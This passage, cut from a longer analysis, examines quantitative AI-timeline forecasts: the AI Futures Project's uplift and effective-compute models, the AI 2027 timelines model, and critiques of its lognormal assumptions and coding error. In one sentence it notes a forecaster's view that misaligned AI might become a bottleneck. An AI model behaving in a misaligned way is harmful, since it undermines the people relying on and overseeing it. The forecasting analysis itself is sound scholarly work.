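| Source of inputs | Algorithmic progress (factors of ten a year) | Growth in spending a year | Median arrival | Chance by 2100 |
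|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.21 to 0.65 | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 80% |
| Tournament experts | 0.15 to 0.23 | 6% to 20% | 2052 | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 0.09 to 0.20 | 6% to 11% | 2065 | 66% |

Differences in growth rates account for almost all of the 29-year shift in the median, since the estimates of current spending differ by less than a factor of two. Progress has since been faster than many modellers assumed. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends Cotra's approach by letting partly automated research speed up progress, and it originally gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

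Old simulations can also contain arrival dates that have already passed. Davidson's *Monte Carlo analysis*, which has a median training requirement of about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, puts the first percentile for AGI in early 2025. Anyone using those results now should delete the runs with past arrival dates before calculating percentiles.

### Three numbers and a date for automated coding

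In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model that forecasts the arrival of Automated Coder, its coding milestone, and is simple enough to work out on paper. The model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, and counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

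The evidence for these numbers is uneven. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in an April survey, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the April figure was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. If staff exaggerated uplift minus 1 by the same factor both times, the exaggeration would not affect the doubling time, but it would inflate the starting level.

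Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | March 2030 |
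| 10x needed | 3.17 | 16 | December 2027 |
| 32x needed | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least, since doubling it delays arrival by only about one doubling time. This is the model's main advantage, because the required uplift is the hardest input to observe. Even the small gap between a present uplift of 1.04x and 1.2x moves the date by a year, because it is a fivefold difference in uplift minus 1.

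The inputs are also likely to be correlated. A forecaster who distrusts the surveys may want both a low present uplift and a slow doubling time. With an uplift of 1.2x and a doubling time of ten months, the wait is 66 months and Automated Coder arrives in early 2032. With 4x and 3.5 months, the wait is nine months and it arrives in May 2027.

To turn the calculation into a distribution, suppose that the number of doublings is normal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 6, and the doubling time is lognormal with an 80% interval of 3 to 8.3 months. If the two are independent, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the wait are about 10, 20 and 39 months. Less than 2% of the probability lies beyond five years. That tail is much thinner than the ones the forecasters published, because a model with constant exponential growth excludes a stalled trend or a fall in investment.

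### The full AI Futures Model

The full model tracks effective compute, the amount of training computation that today's methods would need to match a given AI's performance. Computation and research raise effective compute over time. As it rises, AI automates more coding, which speeds up research. The model calculates when effective compute reaches the level required for Automated Coder.

The forecasters sample the inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, and many of those inputs are guesses that could be off by a multiple. For example, their 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times, about a factor of ten either side of 20. The model also uses a lognormal distribution for how research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, varies across human researchers. This distribution describes differences between people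 rather than uncertainty about an input. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, which implies a σ of 0.42.

Some inputs are deliberately correlated. If coding ability improves quickly in a run, research taste tends to improve quickly too. In the December version with Lifland's inputs, the self-improvement loop was at least as strong as in the group's earlier model in 17% of all runs, compared with 35% of runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027. An early first milestone therefore tends to come with a short wait for the next, so the distribution of TED-AI arrival dates includes more very early and very late dates than it would if the stages were independent.

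#### The three anchors

The crucial unknown is how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. Until August 2026, the forecasters estimated it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. They now have three methods for estimating it.

- **Uplift.** The forecaster enters present coding uplift and its doubling time. The model fits its curve of coding automation to both, and reads off the level at which AI alone would be preferable to humans alone.
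- **Revenue.** The forecaster guesses the leading AI company's annual revenue at Automated Coder. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of benchmark performance that was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected slower growth and used five- to sevenfold a year.
- **Time horizon.** The forecaster guesses how long a task an Automated Coder could complete, and how quickly the horizon grows as effective compute rises.

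The model runs each method separately and combines the results in a mixture, using weights that each forecaster chose. All three forecasters gave uplift the most weight, because its level at Automated Coder is clearer than for the other measures and its growth looks closer to exponential. Revenue is easy to measure but depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

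The time horizon is also measurable, but forecasts based on it are fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. Changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

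A simplified calculation shows how much the wait depends on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. Suppose ten doublings remain and the first takes 4.5 months. If every doubling takes the same time, the wait is 45 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is 29 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 72. These differences are hard to see in a few years of noisy data. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

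The arrival date also depends on which tasks the horizon measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the required horizon refers to real work, those gaps would delay arrival by a little over five doublings, or 20 to 24 months at a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so the true delay would be longer.

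The April 2026 forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still relied entirely on time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required at 80% success from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new doubling time. Overall, his median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

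### Adjusting the output by judgement

A simulation includes only the uncertainty its builder entered, not the chance of a missing bottleneck, a bug or a badly chosen equation. Its distribution is therefore usually too narrow, so the AI Futures forecasters publish a separate overall forecast as well as the model's output.

In December 2025, Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He cited possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data, which the model does not treat separately. He was also influenced by his experience with the group's previous model, which had put superhuman coding in December 2028. He had overruled it with 2030, and he now thought his own date was more accurate. Measured from the end of 2025, his adjusted 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile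 and median would have a 90th percentile of 28 years, so he expressed most of his extra caution by lengthening the late tail.

Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050.

In August 2026, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In his first adjustments, he lowered these to 60% and 80% because he thought unknown problems would more often cause delay, and that unreliable or misaligned AI might become the bottleneck. Some of his other considerations favoured earlier arrival, such as higher spending on data centres than the model assumed. Giving the model 80% weight and a slower alternative 20% would produce the same figures, if the alternative had a 20% chance of arrival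 by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Expressed this way, the adjustment is easier to examine, because others can ask what the slower world would look like and whether it deserves a 20% weight.

Halstead also applied the adjustment to TED-AI by reweighting the simulated runs. To turn 70% by January 2030 into 60%, for instance, each run that reaches Automated Coder by then would count as 0.86 of a run, and each later one as 1.33. He then set limits on the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he gave each run a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. Each run also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case some steps can't be hurried.

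### Whether three matching dates are three pieces of evidence

In August, the three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and because the dates matched, he made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. He also moved his forecast one month earlier because of a comparison with *AI 2027*.

Agreement among the three methods is strong evidence only if they could have been wrong in different ways. They differ in how they set the required level of effective compute, but share the rest of the model. If that shared part understates how much AI already speeds up research, all three dates will be too late. One person also chose the inputs for all three, and he already had a rough view of the arrival date. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards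 their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

Three estimates with equally large errors and a pairwise correlation of ρ are as informative as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.7, they are equivalent to only 1.25 independent estimates, and averaging them reduces the typical error by about 11%, compared with 42% if the errors were fully independent. A weighted mixture doesn't narrow in either case. Mixing three identical distributions returns the same distribution, so Kokotajlo had to add the extra confidence by hand.

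Within three months, there was evidence that the anchors were not very independent: they had agreed on a date, but the model underlying them underestimated the speed of progress. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then.

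### Filtering the simulation with new evidence

For their November update, Lifland and colleagues kept their model and its August distributions, and discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. This is the same conditioning that removes past dates from a forecast. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This milestone, at which AI makes even the best human researchers unnecessary to an AI company, comes after Automated Coder. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

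Filtering 10,000 runs on such an unlikely result would leave fewer than 400, and these come from the tails of the input distributions, which the forecasters had the least reason to examine closely. A result this surprising is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, and gave the acceleration a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the acceleration, their confidence should fall to 44%. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong somewhere, but their preliminary analysis did not firmly establish where.

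They also tried a second filter, which kept only runs where AI had sped up progress by just 1.2 times in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because most runs that passed the first filter had a larger speed-up. Simpler extrapolations put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters concluded that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of arrival in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

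The evidence is weaker for the later milestones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the METR findings provide no evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI, which may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI. The filter can shorten the estimate for that step only through the correlations and equations its builders chose, so if they left out a bottleneck, every run that survives the filter omits it too.

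## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

The timelines forecast published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 used lognormal distributions for almost every uncertain input. The forecasters released their intervals and code, and several critics then reworked the calculations, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of distribution mattered compared with the other assumptions.

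Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder for internal use. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also gave estimates. The AI Futures Model described in the previous section has since replaced this model.

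### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches the task length a superhuman coder would need to handle. The brackets contain 80% intervals.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success, March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
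| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Chance that doublings keep pace, speed up or slow down | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

These horizons count working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought an AI that could do six months of real work would probably be enough. But METR's test tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times were not top experts who already knew the code. He therefore raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years and made the interval so wide that it includes 1,200 years. Jurkovic kept his requirement low partly because METR's human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

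The 15 minutes is a fixed number. The other quantities are lognormal, so each median is the geometric mean of the ends of its interval. The median for Lifland's required horizon is √(1/12 × 1,200) = 10 years. The median doubling time is √(2.5 × 9) ≈ 4.7 months, close to the stated 4.5.

Lifland's central case requires growth from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months at 4.5 months each. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, which is 37 months for 16.3 doublings. If each takes 10% more time, they take 45 × (1.1^n − 1) months, which is 168 months for 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's requirement takes only 10 doublings, the case worked in the previous section.

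Counting from March 2025, Lifland's three cases end in April 2028, April 2031 and early 2039. Changing only the growth assumption, with the inputs held fixed, spreads the dates across about 11 years.

In the speeding-up case, 0.9^n approaches zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Lifland's huge uncertainty about the required horizon therefore has little effect on the wait. Raising the requirement from 1 month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400, lengthens the wait only from 28 months to 41. With a constant doubling time, the same change lengthens it from 42 months to 104.

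Because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the required horizon, a lognormal horizon gives a normal distribution for the number of doublings, with a median of 16.3 and an 80% interval of 9.4 to 23.2. If every doubling takes the same time, the required horizon therefore contributes no skew, and the skew comes from the doubling time, which has a σ of 0.5.

#### Speed-ups from AI research

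The simulation also lets AI speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. This multiplier has a shifted lognormal distribution, meaning that the lognormal is fitted to the multiplier minus 1, because AI help should not push the multiplier below 1. Subtracting 1 from the interval's endpoints gives 1.5 and 39. Their geometric mean is 7.6, and adding 1 back gives a median of about 8.6.

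Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms and computing power each accounted for half of AI progress in 2024, so a multiplier of 3 on algorithms doubles the overall pace. The multiplier climbs from about 1.1 to 8.5 during the simulation. In the original code, the multiplier cuts the wait for a superhuman coder from 73 months to about 38 if the doubling time is constant, and from 37 months to about 19 if doublings speed up. These figures leave out the smaller adjustments for cost and unreleased models. They would put a superhuman coder in May 2028 in the first case and October 2026 in the second. The model's median with Lifland's inputs is August 2027, between the two.

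### Adding up the gaps

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which Lifland forecast with the lognormal discussed earlier. Saturation means a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. An AI with that score would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

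| Gap after saturation | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
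| Specialised company work | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |

Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so the AI crosses the gaps in sequence and the total time is the sum of the months for each gap. The first row comes from a separate small simulation, and the other six come from lognormals fitted to the 80% intervals.

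Lifland's medians match the geometric means of his interval endpoints, but FutureSearch's don't. For work without feedback, FutureSearch gave a median of 18.3 months and an interval of 1.7 to 58 months, whose endpoints have a geometric mean of 9.9. Across the six gaps, its stated medians add up to 62 months and the geometric means to 46. Fitting lognormals only to the interval endpoints would therefore give a shorter forecast than the forecasters intended.

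The median total of several lognormal gaps is usually higher than the sum of their medians. Lifland's medians for the six gaps add up to 24.5 months, but the means add up to 68 months, because any one gap could be very long.

The gaps also tend to be long or short together. Each run of the simulation draws normal values with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, and converts each value into a percentile of the corresponding lognormal. If one gap falls in the longest tenth of its distribution, any other gap has a 47% chance of doing the same, compared with 10% if they were independent. The rationale is that an AI that struggles with one of these skills would probably struggle with the rest.

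If the six gaps were perfectly correlated, their total would have a median of exactly 24.5 months and an 80% interval of 4 to 151 months. At a correlation of 0.7, the median rises to roughly 30 months, because one gap can be unusually long while the others are ordinary. Lowering the correlation further would raise the median again and narrow the interval.

The April forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder were as follows, with 80% intervals in brackets.

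| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method because it estimates the obstacles separately instead of combining them into one very long required time horizon. But the six lognormal gaps are guesses, based on little data, about the weaknesses of an AI that did not yet exist. FutureSearch's guesses add up to two and a half times Lifland's.

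### Lognormal or inverse Gaussian doubling times

In a LessWrong comment on the forecast, Peter Johnson argued that using a lognormal for doubling times puts far too much probability on extremely fast doublings, and that an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be more reasonable. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a steadily drifting but noisy quantity takes to reach a threshold, such as double its starting value.

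The forecast has two doubling-time inputs. The first is the trend as of March 2025, which both methods use, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The second is used only in the benchmarks and gaps method, after AI saturates RE-Bench, and has a wider interval of 0.5 to 18 months. Lifland and Jurkovic widened it because the trend might have sped up or slowed by then, RE-Bench differs from METR's other tasks, and extrapolating METR's trend might overshoot the milestone they had defined.

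Lifland replied that he had asked Claude to plot the lognormal against a matching inverse Gaussian and that the two curves looked very similar. He added that Claude might have made a mistake. Johnson then restated his objection more formally and, in a later comment, limited it to the post-saturation input.

If a lognormal has mean m and log-scale standard deviation σ, the inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance has shape parameter λ = m / (e^(σ²) − 1). This gives λ = 18.9 for the March 2025 input and 1.3 for the post-saturation input, matching the values in the LessWrong discussion.

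| | March 2025, lognormal | March 2025, inverse Gaussian | After saturation, lognormal | After saturation, inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (months) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Median (months) | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Mean (months) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 90th percentile (months) | 9.0 | 9.1 | 18 | 18.7 |
| Chance of less than 1 month | 0.09% | 0.03% | 22% | 29% |

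Lifland was right about the March 2025 input, where the choice of distribution makes almost no difference. For the post-saturation input the curves differ, but in the opposite direction to the one Johnson originally complained about. The inverse Gaussian has a lower median and gives a higher chance of a doubling time under a month. The lognormal gives more probability only to doubling times below about ten days. It gives a 0.7% chance of a time under three days, compared with 0.03% for the inverse Gaussian.

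An error in Johnson's supporting plot probably explains why the problem looked so large to him. The plot compares a lognormal with σ = 1 and mean 4.5 to an inverse Gaussian meant to have the same variance, about 34.5. But its formula sets λ to 34, as if λ were the variance. The variance of an inverse Gaussian with mean m is m³/λ, which is only 2.6 here. At one month, the plotted inverse Gaussian has a cumulative probability of about 5 in a million, while the lognormal has 16% and a correctly matched inverse Gaussian would have 18%. Johnson's later comments use correctly matched values.

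His narrower point is still a good one. The mean post-saturation doubling time is 8 months, slower than the 5.4 months of the March 2025 input, but the median is faster and the 10th percentile is five times faster. In the typical run, the horizon must double about five times after saturation. Before any speed-up from AI research, that takes 15 months at the median but only 2.5 months at the 10th percentile. The early dates therefore depend heavily on a belief that doublings might soon take two weeks, for which there is little evidence.

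Johnson also proposed testing whether an inverse Gaussian plausibly describes a doubling process by checking that its mean divided by λ is far below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. The ratio is 0.28 for the March 2025 input, which passes, and 6.1 for the post-saturation input, which fails. In his view, a distribution this stretched represents a chance that some unknown event will make AI take off suddenly, rather than uncertainty about a growth rate.

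That test assumes the spread comes from random variation around a known rate. The simulation instead draws one starting doubling time per run, so its spread represents ignorance of the rate itself. The lognormal is practical for this purpose because if the doubling time is lognormal, so is the number of doublings per year, and the forecaster gets the same answer whichever they estimate. Johnson acknowledged that his objection might depend on the source of the uncertainty.

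Narrowing the interval would fix the problem, but changing the distribution family would not. Suppose the post-saturation input kept its mean of 8 months but had the same proportional spread as the March 2025 input. Its 10th percentile would rise from 0.5 to 3.7 months and its median from 3 to 7. Five doublings would then take 35 months at the median instead of 15. Making this change means rejecting the forecasters' stated interval, which is equally possible with a lognormal.

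### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much longer critique in June 2025. It mostly used the median value of each input and said little about lognormal sampling. It mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The April model gave this assumption a probability of 40% to 45%, with only a few sentences of justification.

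titotal pointed out that the 45-month limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so it stays the same whatever the starting horizon. Suppose AI began at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. It would need 36 more doublings, but in the speeding-up case they would add only 8 months to Lifland's 37. Johnson had raised the same problem, and Lifland accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

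*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, gave a fuller answer. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it also means that users could not safely change the starting horizon on its own.

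The two sides also disagreed about whether doubling the length of tasks an AI can do gets easier as the tasks get longer. The authors reasoned that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on planning and error correction, skills that carry over between tasks, whereas going from one minute to two depends more on specialised knowledge. They added that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it could reach in finite time only if doublings sped up. titotal thought long tasks might be harder for language models because far more tutorials and worked examples exist for short ones. By December, the authors thought they should have assigned a probability above 45% to doublings speeding up.

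Past data could not determine which curve to use. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other was still at a few months. A lognormal around either curve's parameters would have missed the other possibility.

#### The error in the speed-up

titotal also ran the model backwards. With Jurkovic's inputs, the multiplier for AI's help with research fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. The cause was a coding error. Lifland had intended the multiplier minus 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied exponential growth to the multiplier itself.

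The code set a multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5 at 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when it should have been 1.87. Correcting this in the hand calculation lengthens Lifland's wait from 38 months to 48 if the doubling time is constant, and from 19 months to 24 if the doublings speed up. In the full time-horizon simulation, the authors found that the correction moved the median about 9 months later.

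The authors conceded several other points:

- The graph of time horizons that they had publicised did not come from the model, and the code that drew it had a separate bug.
- The RE-Bench step added little. They had fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own wider or earlier dates, and the write-up had not made this clear.
- One of their arguments for faster doublings, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, was mistaken.
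- Even the "exponential" case sped up over time, because the simulation added AI's help with research to it.

The AI 2027 forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They still rejected the charge that the model was bad, arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Together, the corrections moved the time-horizon median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The change was large for a forecast whose original median was only 28 months away, though the early date remained plausible.

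### Which changes moved the dates

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, crediting Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. The time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. He reported how many months each change moved the median.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
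|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 13 later | 8 later |
| Chance of faster doublings rises with the horizon | 5 later | 1 earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 later | 2 later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 earlier | 3 earlier |
| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | none | 4 later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | none | 2 later |
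| Uncertainty about how much faster each doubling gets | 1 later | 1 later |

The rows don't add up exactly to the totals of 18 and 15 months, because each comes from a separate set of 5,000 runs and the changes interact. None of the changes replaced the lognormal with another family. Two came close by giving a spread to quantities the April model had treated as fixed, and these added about 4 months to one median and 3 to the other. Almost all the rest of the 18 and 15 months came from assumptions about how research turns into progress. The 9-month error was also in the growth calculation, and together with the 18 months from May it accounts for the whole move to November 2029.

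Other tests of the model also suggest that growth assumptions mattered most. When titotal removed AI's help with research from the benchmarks and gaps model, the median with Lifland's inputs moved four years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that the May models gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Someone confident that doublings would not speed up on their own would get a much lower figure, though still above 10%.

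The growth assumptions also changed the shape of the output distribution. In the time-horizon method, the May revisions delayed the 10th percentile by six months, the median by 18 months and the 90th percentile by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052. The result was no longer close to lognormal, even though most of the inputs were. A lognormal starting in May 2025 with the same revised 80% interval, April 2026 to 2052, would have its median in mid-2030, over a year later than the model's median.

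### Drawing the curves by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight asks whether the forecast needed a formal model. Dynomight argues that simulation is most useful when a system's rules are well understood but their consequences are too complicated to work out in one's head. Climate forecasts are an example, because physicists understand most of the parts and a computer can track how they interact. The time-horizon method, by contrast, mainly predicts how fast one line on a graph will rise, and nobody knows the rule the line follows.

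As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 possible futures by hand on METR's graph and counted how many had crossed each threshold by each year.

| Horizon needed at 80% success | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |
| Curves that cross by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |

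These percentiles appear to cover only the curves that cross the threshold by 2050. Otherwise the 10th percentile for a 10-year horizon could not be earlier than the one for a 1-year horizon, since every curve has to pass one year first. The restriction matters most for the 10-year horizon, which 46% of the curves don't reach by 2050. The overall median for that threshold is later than 2045, not 2037.7. Conditional and overall medians differ in the same way when a fitted curve assigns some probability to the event never happening.

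With Lifland's median requirement of 10 years, the hand-drawn curves give a date more than 15 years later than his revised model did. The data were much the same, so most of the gap reflects different views about whether the trend would speed up or stall. That supports dynomight's claim that the forecasts depend mostly on judgement. It also shows why, as dynomight argues in the model's defence, a technical mistake in the model is weak evidence that AI progress will slow down.

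One weakness of the method is that each curve carries 2% of the probability, so the 10th percentile depends on about five curves. One reader objected that people must already have probabilities in mind to decide how many steep curves to draw, and that drawing the curves only makes those probabilities less precise. Another replied that imagining one future at a time is easier than stating the chance of reaching a given horizon by a given date.

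Mistakes are also easier to find in a formal model. titotal could run the code backwards and find a multiplier of 0.6 in 2022, and Johnson could change the starting horizon and see that the result barely changed. A hand-drawn curve has no multiplier to check, so a similar inconsistency in the reasoning behind it could go unnoticed.

Lifland combined the two approaches when preparing the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. He estimated by intuition how hard successive doublings would be, without first working out what his guesses implied for the formula. His guesses suggested that the formula made doublings speed up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other formulas, found no similarly simple one that fitted his guesses better, and kept the old one for the successor model with a slightly weaker speed-up of 8% per doubling.

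## Comparing a distribution with expert forecasts

Most published expert forecasts are either a few percentiles from one person or a single curve averaged over many people. Comparing a fitted distribution with one person's percentiles requires knowing whether those percentiles have a lognormal shape. The position and width of an averaged curve can depend heavily on how the analysts worded the question and combined the answers.

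### A quick test for lognormal shape

A lognormal's median equals the geometric mean of its 10th and 90th percentiles, or of any other symmetrical pair, such as the 20th and 80th. Readers can use this to check whether a forecast that gives the median and one such pair is consistent with a lognormal. They first need to convert each date to a waiting time from the day of the forecast.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival date of Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The table measures time from August 2026 and also includes Ord's forecast for transformative AI, which failed the same test earlier.

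| Forecaster | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Geometric mean of 10th and 90th | Median ÷ 10th | 90th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5, 15 and 44 months | 14.8 months | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | 5, 29 and 281 months | 37.5 months | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Lifland | 10, 41 and 530 months | 73 months | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Ord | 3, 12 and 100 years | 17.3 years | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kokotajlo's forecast almost exactly meets the lognormal condition that the geometric mean of the 10th and 90th percentiles equals the median. The geometric mean is 14.8 months and the median is 15. This gap is smaller than the rounding error, since moving his 10th percentile by half a month changes the geometric mean by about 0.7 months. The starting date matters more. Counting from January 2026 would have given a geometric mean of 24.7 months and a median of 22, which would have made his forecast seem to have a heavy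 late tail.

For the other three, the median is well below the geometric mean, so their late tails are heavier than a lognormal's. A lognormal through Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles has its median in September 2032 and gives a 36% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030, compared with his 50%. Halstead's distribution has the shape one would expect, because his adjustment was equivalent to mixing a fast model with a slower alternative. A median above the geometric mean would indicate a late tail thinner than the lognormal's, as with the gamma.

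A forecast that passes isn't necessarily lognormal, since the log-logistic passes the test too.

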